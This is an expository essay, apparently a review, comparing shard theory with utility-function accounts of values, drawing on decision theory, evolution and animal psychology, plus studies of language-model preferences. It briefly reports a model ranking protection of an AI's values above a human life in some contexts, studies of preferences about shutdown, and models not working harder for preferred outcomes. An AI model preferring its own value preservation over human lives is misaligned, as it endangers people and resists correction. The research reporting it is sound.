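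The main theoretical support for this view is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. The theorem assumes that the chooser can compare any two lotteries (completeness) and prefers A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C (transitivity). It also assumes that very small changes in probability never reverse a strict preference (continuity), and that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery leaves the preference between them unchanged (independence). Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they were maximizing expected utility, which is the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by probability.

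Suppose a child prefers juice to water and water to milk. We can give juice a utility of 1 and milk a utility of 0, since the scale is arbitrary, like a thermometer's. If she is indifferent between getting water for certain and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of juice and a 40 percent chance of milk, water has a utility of 0.6. A coin flip between juice and milk has an expected utility of 0.5, so the theorem implies that she will choose water over the coin flip.

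The theorem doesn't specify how she decides. She might calculate averages, follow habits that happen to fit together, or have a dozen shards whose combined influence produces the same choices. It also doesn't show that any real person or network meets its conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates the claim that people approximately maximize a utility function from the claim that rational agents should. Shard theory is an alternative only to the first claim.

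### Bids and grades

Pope and Turner argue that values bid for options, whereas a utility function grades them. The juice-shard makes the child more likely to think of going to the kitchen, and then favors that plan. A utility function would only score the plan after something else had proposed it, and a separate search would have to find the highest-scoring plan. A utility function also grades outcomes the child will never consider, such as owning a juice factory, while a shard has no effect on plans that never come to mind.

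If every active shard scores each plan and the child takes the plan with the highest total, that total is itself a grade, which makes this contrast less sharp. The remaining difference is which plans come up and which shards are active at the time.

Pope and Turner also argue that values vary with context while a utility function is fixed. For example, the child wants juice more when she is thirsty. But a defender of utility functions can treat "juice when thirsty" and "juice when full" as two outcomes with different utilities under one fixed function. To answer this, Pope and Turner need a case where the context affects the choice without changing the outcome in any way the person cares about.

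### The sweets aisle

Pope and Turner give the example of a person who avoids the sweets aisle in a supermarket because they expect to give in to temptation there. Pope and Turner say an expected-utility maximizer would not do this. It would buy sweets if it preferred to have them, and otherwise it could walk down the aisle without buying any, so a detour would only waste effort. In shard theory, the detour makes sense for the same reason as hiding the Oreos from a person on a diet.

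The argument assumes that a set of options, or menu, is exactly as good as its best member:

U(A) = max over x in A of u(x)

Adding an option to menu A can then never make it worse. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, drop this assumption. They describe someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but expects to crave a hamburger at noon, and who therefore picks a vegetarian restaurant. They give a menu the following utility:

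U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u ranks the options as the person would if they could commit to one in advance, and v measures how tempting each option is. When the time comes to choose, the person takes the option with the highest u + v. The last term subtracts the temptation of the most tempting option on the menu, so resisting it has a cost. Suppose the supermarket sells fruit and sweets:

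| Option | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Sweets | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A menu with only fruit has a utility of 6 − 1 = 5, and a menu with only sweets has 5 − 3 = 2. With both on the menu, the person buys fruit, but the utility is only 6 − 3 = 3. Avoiding the sweets is worth 2 units, so the person will take any detour that lowers utility by less than 2. If they arrive hungry and v for sweets rises to 5, they buy sweets, which now total 7 against 6 for fruit. The menu then has a utility of 7 − 5 = 2, the same as a menu with only sweets.

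This person has the same consistent preferences throughout. Economists since Robert Strotz in the 1950s had explained such behavior by a change of preferences, so that in the morning a person tries to prevent the choice they would otherwise make at lunchtime. Gul and Pesendorfer explain it without such a change. Pope and Turner's claim is therefore true of a maximizer who cares only about what they end up eating and expects their preferences to stay the same, but not of expected-utility maximizers in general.

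However, the model is more complicated than the one it replaces. It assigns values to menus as well as meals, and it needs two rankings, which a shard theorist could interpret as two influences that add up. If the person knows that the shop keeps sweets behind the counter, those sweets are still on the menu, so in Gul and Pesendorfer's model they are as tempting as sweets on display, whereas shard theory predicts that seeing the sweets matters. A utility theorist could make v depend on what is in view, but this would add another number to the model.

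Gul and Pesendorfer also assume that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the combined menu ranks between them. If an aisle with only chocolate is better than one with only toffee, an aisle with both could then be worse than the chocolate aisle, but never worse than the toffee aisle. They acknowledge that temptation might accumulate as options are added, but exclude this to stay close to the standard model. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation Driven Preferences* that the assumption excludes plausible kinds of temptation, and they propose other conditions for an agent who is rational apart from being tempted. Shard theory allows for cumulative temptation, since chocolate and toffee could activate different shards.

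### When "has a utility function" is empty

If we can keep adding to what a utility function takes into account, it can fit any behavior at all. Let a history be a complete record of what an agent observes and does. For any policy that picks one action in each situation, we can define:

U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one the policy picks, and 0 otherwise

The policy always gets the maximum score of 1, so it maximizes expected utility. The same is true of a thermostat, a baby waving her arms at random, and a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle only on Tuesdays. No behavior could count against the claim that an agent has a utility function of this kind. The function is also useless for prediction, because we can't tell which histories score 1 unless we already know what the policy does.

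The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't prevent this, because they leave open what counts as an outcome, and here every history is a separate outcome. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs for the similar point that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices. They conclude that the real test is whether the function predicts new choices.

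Language models provide a less artificial example. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) observe that when a language model has to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), its choices exactly fit a standard economic model in which each option has a utility plus some random noise. The fit is automatic because the softmax function has the same form as the economic model. We can therefore read any language model's logits as utilities for any one question. These utilities tell us something about the language model's preferences only if an option's score stays much the same when the wording or the alternatives change.

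The claim becomes informative again if the utility function's complexity is limited. A chess player's utility function can be as short as 1 for a win, one half for a draw and 0 for a loss. Combined with a good search, it predicts many of a strong player's moves in positions nobody has seen before. The function built from histories, by contrast, is as complicated as the policy.

The same objection applies to shards. We could invent one shard for every situation an agent might face, whose only rule is to do whatever the policy does there. Each would be active in some context and influence a decision, but together they would just be a lookup table. Pope and Turner's requirement that a shard trace back to similar reinforcement events rules out some of these shards, if we know the agent's history. Otherwise, saying that an agent has shards is informative only if a few shards account for many decisions.

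### Consequences without one fixed objective

Turner distinguishes making decisions based on modelled consequences from searching for the maximum of one objective that is the same in every situation. Someone choosing a holiday may predict fairly accurately what each trip would be like, yet give more weight to adventure when talking to friends and more to cost when looking at a bank statement. This person acts on predicted consequences but has no single fixed objective. Turner thinks agents with shards can be very consequentialist in this way, so evidence that an agent plans ahead doesn't by itself favor either the utility-function description or the shard description.

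Turner also expects many such agents to become more like expected-utility maximizers. He imagines an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds, and whose dog-shard makes it daydream about dogs at work. The daydreaming leaves it with fewer diamonds and able to look after fewer dogs. Both shards would do better under a consistent way of making decisions, so an agent with enough time and ability to modify itself would tend to adopt one.

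Turner sees the resulting utility function as a tool that the agent makes for its own use and evaluates using its existing shards. Those shards would weigh against a function if the agent could foresee that maximizing it would fill the universe with objects that only vaguely resembled dogs and diamonds. Turner also thinks the agent would become consistent mainly in situations it expects to meet, since working out what to do in the others would waste effort.

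A commenter asked why the agent wouldn't explicitly maximize a function that represented both shards' values. This would stop the shards from interfering with each other even in situations that neither had foreseen. The commenter also doubted that individual shards would be clever enough to choose a good function. If agents do come to maximize such a function, a utility function would describe the mature agent better, and shards would explain how it came to have that function.

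The two views conflict more directly over existing systems. Turner has offered to bet that shards describe even GPT-4, a language model from 2023, better than a consequentialist account does.

### How coherent language models' preferences are

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, provide the best-known evidence on the other side. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 language models many pairs of these outcomes, in both orders, and asked which one each model would prefer. To summarize the answers, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around a mean μ with variance σ²:

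P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the language model should choose x about 76 percent of the time. This description is much shorter than a list of choices, because about 1,000 numbers cover 124,750 possible pairs.

The larger the language model, the better its fitted utility function predicted choices left out of the fit. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also rated lotteries closer to their expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the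 time.

These were mostly answers to hypothetical questions. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead made 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models strongly favored whichever option was in a particular position. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for occupational tasks, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of 13 models.

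Ajayi and colleagues tested whether preferences carry over to new versions of the same outcomes. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, ordered from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent preferences should never choose an outcome less often after it improves. On average, the models met this standard in only 59.5 percent of the comparisons, and the full-size GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini. But even one small dip across the seven versions counted as a failure, and a curve that never falls still fitted the choices closely, with an average R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. The models therefore seem to have something like a utility function with many local errors.

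Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, come closest to testing Pope and Turner's claim about context. They had five models choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but about 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when writing the school essay, but in none of them when writing the news article or the Reddit post, or when it had no writing task.

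Trhlik and colleagues also compared how much one outcome was worth relative to another. For the median pair, this exchange rate was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. Ratios can exaggerate the change when a utility is close to zero, but the rate between large sums of money and a human life also varied by a factor of about 1.9. A single utility function therefore describes the broad ordering well but the finer trade-offs badly. The shifts fit shard theory, but they could also come from the models' predictions of what each audience wants to read.

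A model's measured preferences also depend on the form of the question. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory, in five different formats. In the five models that gave enough usable answers, 87.6 percent of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the format. This suggests that a utility function fitted to one format captures little of what distinguishes a particular model's preferences. The models could still share a stable ranking, because the figure leaves out any preferences they have in common.

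A ranking of outcomes can also predict a model's choices without predicting how hard the model will work for each outcome. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that correctly predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices in seven models. They then gave the models writing tasks and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-utility outcome 51.2 percent of the time, close to chance. An explicit appeal for effort produced the preferred version 76.8 percent of the time, which shows that the models were able to do better.

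### Predicting choices in new contexts

Both descriptions can fit choices that an agent has already made, so the useful comparison is which one predicts choices in new contexts with fewer parameters. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) make part of this comparison in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They assume that a model has several internally consistent rankings and that each answer comes from one of them at random. Three such rankings are enough to create a cycle. If a model follows A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability two thirds.

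Chawla and colleagues had seven models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Several rankings predicted held-out choices better than one, though not every model needed several. Gemma 4 31B effectively used one ranking for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes. The better description may therefore depend on the subject as well as the model. Context activates a shard, but chance selects among these rankings, so they are not yet shards.

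A fuller test would let context determine how much each shard contributes. With 50 outcomes and five contexts, one fixed utility function needs 50 numbers, and a separate function for each context needs 250. Suppose instead that there are two shards, each with its own score for every outcome and a gate, which is a number that scales the shard's contribution in a given context. This description needs 2 × 50 + 2 × 5 = 110 numbers.

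The fixed function predicts every choice in a sixth context without any new numbers. The shard description needs two new gates, which researchers could estimate from a few choices and then use to predict the rest. If its predictions were no better than those of the fixed function, the utility description would be preferable because it needs fewer numbers. If they were much better, the model would have a few influences that recur in different proportions, as shard theory predicts, though only its training history could show whether these influences came from similar reinforcement events. Trhlik and colleagues have released more than 1.2 million choices made in five contexts, so researchers could already try this by fitting both descriptions to four contexts and predicting the fifth.

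## The view that evolution built many of our desires in

A history of rewards can't explain all of a person's motivation, because something had to make sugar rewarding in the first place. Natural selection did that, and some people think it also built a large set of desires into every person. The word "shard" comes from an essay that takes a view of this kind.

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why people don't simply want to reproduce. Natural selection favors only inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, including those passed on by relatives. Yet people use birth control, eat sweets that harm them and listen to Bach.

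A creature that cared only about fitness is possible in principle. Yudkowsky argues that even without a separate drive to eat, it would eat because it knew that starving animals leave no offspring, and that it would give up sweets once they became harmful.

A creature that wanted only fitness would need to understand fitness and much of what raises it, and nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the 20th century. Animals were also learning from reward long before any of them could plan far ahead. Genes could build a brain that found fatty food rewarding, even though that brain couldn't foresee that body fat would get it through the winter. When planning evolved, animals needed only a fairly small change to plan how to get what they already found rewarding. Replacing all those rewards with the single goal of fitness would have meant redesigning the brain, which evolution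 can't do quickly. Yudkowsky describes the result as "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire."

Turner, who suggested the name to Pope, also liked the comparison with crystals. A crystal can have several faces, as a shard can have several subshards, and a crystal can grow, as a shard does with repeated reinforcement. The word "shard" also means a piece of something larger.

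### Two kinds of shard

Yudkowsky's shards are evolved drives, meaning inborn tendencies to find certain things rewarding or to react to them in a certain way. They differ from the shards of shard theory as follows:

| | Evolved drive | Shard in shard theory |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped it | Selection over many generations | Reinforcement events within one life |
| Where it is | In the genome, and in circuits that genes build, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem | In learned connections, mostly in the cortex |
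| What activates it | Sensations and bodily states, such as sweetness or hunger | Anything the brain represents, including memories and plans |
| Whether it can point at concepts learned later | Disputed | Yes |

The account of where the drives are located in the brain comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts out random, and a Steering Subsystem, which works in ways that genes specify. Turner says shard theory draws heavily on Byrnes's picture of the brain.

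Yudkowsky's account also involves learning. Genes make an apple taste good, and the animal's brain then works out how to get more apples. Shard theory explains the child's love of juice in the same way, but uses "shard" for a different part of the process. Yudkowsky's shard is the taste for sweetness, which nearly everyone shares, while Pope and Turner's is what one child has learned to do to get juice.

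Byrnes illustrates the difference in a comment on *The heritability of human values* (2022), a critique of shard theory by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller. Byrnes likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbor Dani and thousands of other things. Genes presumably contribute to his sense of taste and beauty, but he has no gene for liking the Charles River. He would probably like it a bit more if he'd had his first kiss there. He guesses that the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code to describe, and that an adult's desires would take millions or billions.

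The main disagreement is over how much is inborn. Yudkowsky lists forming strong alliances and discovering important truths among the things evolution made rewarding. These rewards are harder to explain than the reward from sugar, because no sense organ detects something like an alliance.

### Whether genes can point at a learned concept

Turner argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't reward such things directly. He compares the genome to an engineer who wants to build an AI that values trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree, but nobody knows before training which parts of its network will represent that concept. So the engineer can't write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the AI thinks there are.

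If the cortex learns its concepts from experience, as shard theory assumes, the neurons that represent death will differ from one person to the next, so genes have no fixed place to connect a fear circuit to. Turner infers that genes can't build a circuit that fires exactly when a person is thinking about death. He says the same about thoughts of family, cheating on a partner and someone's higher status. But the wiring of the senses is predictable, so genes could connect a detector for cute faces to cells in the retina and have it trigger reward.

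Concepts might form in predictable places relative to one another, with edges in one area, shapes in the next and people somewhere beyond. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth are organized very differently. A circuit that relied on the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they care about other people. So this circuit either doesn't exist or isn't the main reason that people care about each other.

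Turner first estimated a 4 percent chance that genes can access several interesting mental events. He raised it to 8 percent after talking with Ngo, then lowered it to 3 percent, partly because of an old dispute over whether pecking is innate in chicks. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz thought it was, but Daniel Lehrman pointed to research tracing it to movements the embryo makes inside the egg.

Commenters on *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* suggested several ways an inborn circuit might find a concept later, even if genes can't specify its location in advance. Genes might encode a few rough examples of a tree, and a circuit could then connect to whichever neurons respond to them most strongly. A circuit could similarly identify death as whatever follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act. Turner thinks genes would have as much trouble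 locating many of these clues as locating death itself.

Imprinting is a better example because it happens in real animals. A newly hatched chick has a crude inborn detector for large things moving nearby, which are nearly always its parents. The detector guides the chick while the rest of its brain learns to recognize them, and afterwards the chick follows only them. If a person is there instead, the chick may follow the person. Pope and Turner accept this mechanism because the detector relies on sight. They therefore accept that genes can guide an animal toward something it has to learn to recognize, if some sensory sign usually accompanies it. Ngo objected that the method Turner and Pope call roundabout might be what someone else means by specifying a value directly.

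Kulveit thinks bodily signals give evolution another way to shape desires. Animals had circuits for regulating hunger and responding to danger long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting what those circuits will do. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon is enough to set off the old fear response. Turner asked for evidence that genes can reach abstract concepts this way. The weapon example shows that a learned thought can trigger an inborn reaction, but the link between them could also be learned.

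An aversion to death may not need any special circuit. Pope points out that death would ruin almost everything else a person wants. He would also hate to have his arm turn into a balloon animal, though evolution can't have built in an aversion to that.

### What heritability shows

Miller considers shard theory too close to the idea that the mind starts as a blank slate. His main evidence is heritability, the proportion of the variation in a trait within a group that is due to genetic differences:

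heritability = genetic variance / total variance

Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. A simple estimate is therefore twice the difference between the two correlations:

heritability ≈ 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

Miller puts the heritability of political values at roughly 0.4, and cites evidence that moral and religious values are heritable too. Heritability would be about 0.4 if, for example, political views had a correlation of 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins. A 2015 analysis of twin studies found an average heritability of 0.49 across 17,804 traits of all kinds, and growing up in the same family typically had little effect.

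Pope replied that he already expected genes to explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. His and Turner's claim is about how genes influence values, which heritability alone doesn't settle. Turner's example is mathematical ability, which is heritable even though our ancestors faced no selection for doing mathematics. He doubts that genes build circuits for it. They could instead affect how well certain brain regions learn, or how those regions are wired at the start.

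The reaching infant shows how a learning setting could have this effect. If genes doubled the infant's learning rate, one rewarded reach would raise the probability of reaching to about 85 percent rather than 77 percent. Identical twins would have the same learning rate, so they would tend to develop more similar juice-shards than fraternal twins, even though none of their genes refer to juice.

Miller also argues that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience shapes the rest, heritability should fall with age. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood. Byrnes finds such a rise unsurprising, because people need time to find the ways of living that suit their inborn rewards. In his example, Alice's genes would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but she has a sheltered childhood and becomes an authoritarian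 only when she first hears those ideas as an adult. Byrnes adds that inborn rewards also change with development, as sex drive does at puberty.

Heritability is a poor guide to what is inborn. Moore and Shenk (2016) explain that it measures how far differences in DNA account for differences in a trait within a group, not whether or how DNA produces the trait. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer likewise treats the inference from "heritable" to "genetic" as a misconception. Conversely, if everyone had exactly the same inborn liking for sugar, its heritability would be zero, because there would be no variation to explain. Miller's figures are evidence against any version of shard theory that assumes everyone has identical reward circuits and learning settings, but Pope and Turner don't need that assumption.

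Miller also rejects Turner's argument about the genome. Genes build a spine or a retina without access to the finished organ, so he sees no reason why they couldn't build a fear of death. Pope answered that the difficulty arises only when an inborn circuit has to connect to something learned, and building a spine requires no such connection. Another commenter contrasted the blink reflex, which babies have at birth, with the desire for dollar bills, which nobody is born with.

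Miller then pointed to jumping spiders, whose extra, backward-facing eyes detect approaching predators. He considers this a built-in fear of death. Turner agreed that evolution shapes animals to avoid dying. But the spider only has to detect predators, so the example doesn't show that genes can locate the idea of death.

One commenter proposed testing this more directly by looking for a gene whose only noticeable effect is on how people think about seeking power. Finding one would suggest that genes can influence behavior at the level of single concepts, but failing to find one would show little because, as Miller notes, most traits depend on many genes and each gene affects many traits.

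### Inborn reactions with learned triggers

Byrnes agrees with Turner that genes can't connect a circuit to the particular neurons that represent death, but he thinks the inborn part of motivation is complex. He uses disgust to show how both can be true. The disgust reaction, a partly involuntary set of muscle movements and feelings, is inborn, while the concept of disgust is learned and differs between cultures. Most of the reaction's triggers are also learned, such as hearing someone say, "I'm gonna lick my armpit." Some smells and tastes can trigger it without any learning because the brainstem receives them directly.

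This leaves the problem of how a situation the brain has learned to recognize comes to trigger the right reaction. In his work on social instincts, Byrnes gives the example of being insulted, where a learned representation of an insult has to set off an inborn response. He suggests that crude visual detectors, involuntary attention and learning in the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion, work together to make the connection. The fear of snakes may develop in a similar way. According to one theory, people have no inborn fear of snakes but tend to notice snakelike shapes, which makes the fear easier to learn.

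There could be many such inborn signals. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a 2016 proposal that evolution gave the brain many highly specific cost functions, or measures of error, which train different parts of the cortex. If so, genes could shape even complex social desires without encoding where in the brain any concept will be. Byrnes presents his account of social instincts as a sketch, and the details of the wiring are still uncertain.

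### Whether an evolved drive is a shard

The disgust reaction meets two of the three conditions in Pope and Turner's definition. It is active only in some contexts, and it influences decisions, since a person who gags at the smell of spoiled milk will put the glass down. But the reaction fails the third condition because it doesn't come from reinforcement events. The learned link between an armpit and disgust could qualify as a shard if the experiences that created it count as reinforcement.

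If evolved drives are shards, then the definition of a shard can't require that reinforcement formed it. Treating natural selection as a kind of reinforcement wouldn't solve this, because reward changes the circuits of an individual learner, while selection changes which genes are common in a population.

Without the origin condition, the definition would be close to Udell's, and it would cover the mothers that care for their first young right after birth. But it would lose much of its predictive power, because a theorist who couldn't find a suitable history of rewards could always suggest that the behavior once helped our ancestors.

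Keeping the condition means shards explain only part of human motivation. The theory must then account for evolved drives separately, because they can influence behavior directly as well as supply rewards. Keeping the condition fits Pope and Turner's account better, since they already treat the sugar reward as inborn and not as a shard. It also makes it easier to explain cravings that change with the body's needs, because an inborn circuit could adjust those cravings without new learning.

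Some cases would still be hard to classify, such as a newborn's sucking. It begins as a reflex, but milk then rewards it and may change how the baby does it. CHAI describes shards as "formed by reinforcement events", which excludes the original reflex even if rewards later strengthen it. Pope and Turner's phrase "downstream of" is looser and might include the modified reflex, though only the modifications would come from reinforcement.

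## Telling a value from a habit or a craving: tests from animal psychology

Past rewards can influence an agent's behavior without making it care about anything. In Pope and Turner's broad sense of "value", a rat that presses a lever out of habit has a value, and so does one that presses because it wants the food. In everyday speech, only the second rat values the food. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have had an experiment that distinguishes these cases. They have also studied cravings, which fit neither description well.

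### Outcome devaluation

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the test, which has three stages. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unwelcome while the lever is out of reach, for example by letting the rat eat some and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. In the last stage, the rat can press the lever again, but no food arrives.

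The test must leave out the food. Otherwise, the rat could stop pressing simply because pressing now had a nasty result. If the rat presses less without the food than a rat whose food is still good, it must have combined two facts it learned on separate occasions, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad. If it presses just as much, the sight of the lever is probably enough to make it press.

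Adams found that the result depends on practice. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, moderately trained rats press less after devaluation, while overtrained rats keep pressing as before. Psychologists usually explain this as a change from goal-directed action to habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes a goal-directed action as one an animal performs with the goal in memory, and a habit as one it performs more automatically. This suggests a simple rule that habits survive devaluation and goal-directed influences don't.

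Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, relate the distinction to two ways of learning about reward. A model-free learner stores an estimate of how much reward an action leads to, with no record of what the reward was. A model-based learner uses its world model to predict what the action will lead to and how good that will be. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* simulates the test with an agent that earns a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then visiting a food tray. Poison then changes the food's value to −1. Ignoring any discount for delay, a model-free learner still values pressing at 1 until it presses again and gets the bad food, while a model-based learner can calculate the new value of −1 at once.

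### What the devaluation test can miss

One rat can show habitual and goal-directed behavior at the same time. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing a lever for food that the experimenters had paired with nausea, but they visited the food tray less often. The same food rewards had reinforced both behaviors, so shard theory would assign both to one food-shard. The test therefore classifies subshards, and a single shard can contain both a habit and a goal-directed influence.

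The effect of practice is also less regular than Adams's result suggests. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they had just drunk some. With practice, some rats became less sensitive to devaluation, but others became more sensitive. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports an effect of devaluation after moderate training but not after limited or extended training. Rats trained for 16 sessions responded to the food's lower value, but rats trained for two or eight did not clearly do so. Habit-like pressing can therefore appear before much practice.

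A habit and a goal can also contribute to the same action. Suppose a rat can press a lever or do something else, and the logit for doing something else is 0. Habit adds 1 to the logit for pressing and the prospect of food adds 2, so the rat presses 95 percent of the time. If devaluing the food removes the 2, the rat presses 73 percent of the time. But if long practice has raised habit's contribution to 3, devaluation lowers pressing only from 99 to 95 percent, which an experimenter could easily miss. The rat would then seem to act purely from habit, even though the prospect of food still added 2 to the logit before devaluation.

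A rat might keep pressing for other reasons. Terry Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, object that many researchers define a habit only by its insensitivity to the goal's value, which a strong craving could also produce. They add that people with addictions often have to find new ways to get money and drugs, which a fixed habit would not enable them to do.

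Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training might blur an animal's idea of the outcome, from one particular flavor to tasty food in general. They compare this to smelling an unfamiliar dish in the street and feeling hungry without knowing what it is. An animal with such a blurred idea might keep working after one flavor had become disgusting, because it would still care about food.

### Wanting without liking

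Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call the pull that rewards and their cues exert incentive salience, or "wanting", and the pleasure of the reward itself "liking". The quotation marks distinguish "wanting" from a considered desire. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they argued that the brain chemical dopamine is responsible for "wanting" but isn't needed for pleasure or for learning about rewards.

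Part of their evidence comes from facial expressions. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the brain's main reward areas never ate voluntarily, but still licked their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more but didn't seem to like it more.

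The 2024 review adds evidence from people. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, rate the taste of milkshakes normally. Of those who take certain drugs that act on dopamine receptors, up to 45 percent may develop strong new urges, for instance to gamble. Over ten years, people who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In one experiment, cocaine users repeatedly chose a button that delivered a dose too small to feel, although they said both buttons gave a placebo.

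An animal can even crave something painful. In *Wanting what hurts*, researchers stimulated cells in the amygdala when rats encountered a rod that gave electric shocks. The rats kept going back to the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The researchers interpret this as attraction to the rod, and think the shocks may have remained unpleasant. An animal can therefore crave a cue without caring about what the cue leads to.

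Terry Robinson and Berridge think researchers now largely agree that dopamine's main role in reward is in "wanting", not "liking". But they are assessing their own theory, and researchers still dispute parts of it. Some associate addiction with too little dopamine activity rather than an overreaction to drug cues. Others doubt that the theory applies to opioids. Terry Robinson and Berridge argue that it does in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026), but acknowledge the controversy.

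Dopamine may well have a role in learning too. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) reviews evidence that dopamine neurons signal the difference between expected and actual reward, which many learning algorithms use to update their estimates. Pope and Turner's account relies on this kind of learning signal, which changes how an animal acts in future. If dopamine also produces "wanting", the reward system influences the present choice as well.

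### Cues that increase effort

An experiment called Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer isolates a cue's effect on motivation. A rat learns that a tone predicts food, which arrives whatever the rat does. In separate sessions without the tone, it learns to press a lever for food. When the experimenters later play the tone while the lever is available, the rat presses more. It has never pressed the lever during the tone before, so the tone can't be triggering an old habit.

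The transfer is specific if the tone increases effort for the same food it predicts, and general if it increases effort for something else, such as another food. A cue for an electric shock can reduce effort for food. These results resemble Pope and Turner's bids, since a cue for juice could favor any action that leads to juice, including actions the child learned without the cue.

But transfer doesn't show that the animal still values the outcome. Dayan and Berridge discuss a 2004 study by Peter Holland in which a cue still made rats press more for a food after it had lost its value, though they put their heads into the food dish less often when the cue appeared. Habits and cue-driven motivation can also increase together, as they did after repeated doses of cocaine in *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*. A researcher therefore needs both tests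 to distinguish the two.

### The salt experiment

Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed that a cue's attractiveness can change before an animal has any chance to learn. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquids into their mouths. Whenever one metal lever slid into the cage, the rat received a solution about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers did not affect what the rats received. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

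After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its taste, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt shortage. The rats had never been short of salt. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any solution. The rats approached it the first time it appeared and sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change.

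The rats had not yet tasted the solution in their new condition, so they couldn't have learned that it would now taste good. When they tasted it later that day, they mostly showed signs of pleasure. Several days later, after their sodium levels had recovered, the lever became partly repulsive again, although they had not tasted the strong solution since.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier experiment that used tones in place of levers. In rats short of salt, neurons in part of the reward circuitry fired at least as strongly to the tone paired with salt as to the one paired with sugar. A rat can't walk up to a tone, so the neurons were not just responding to the rat's approach.

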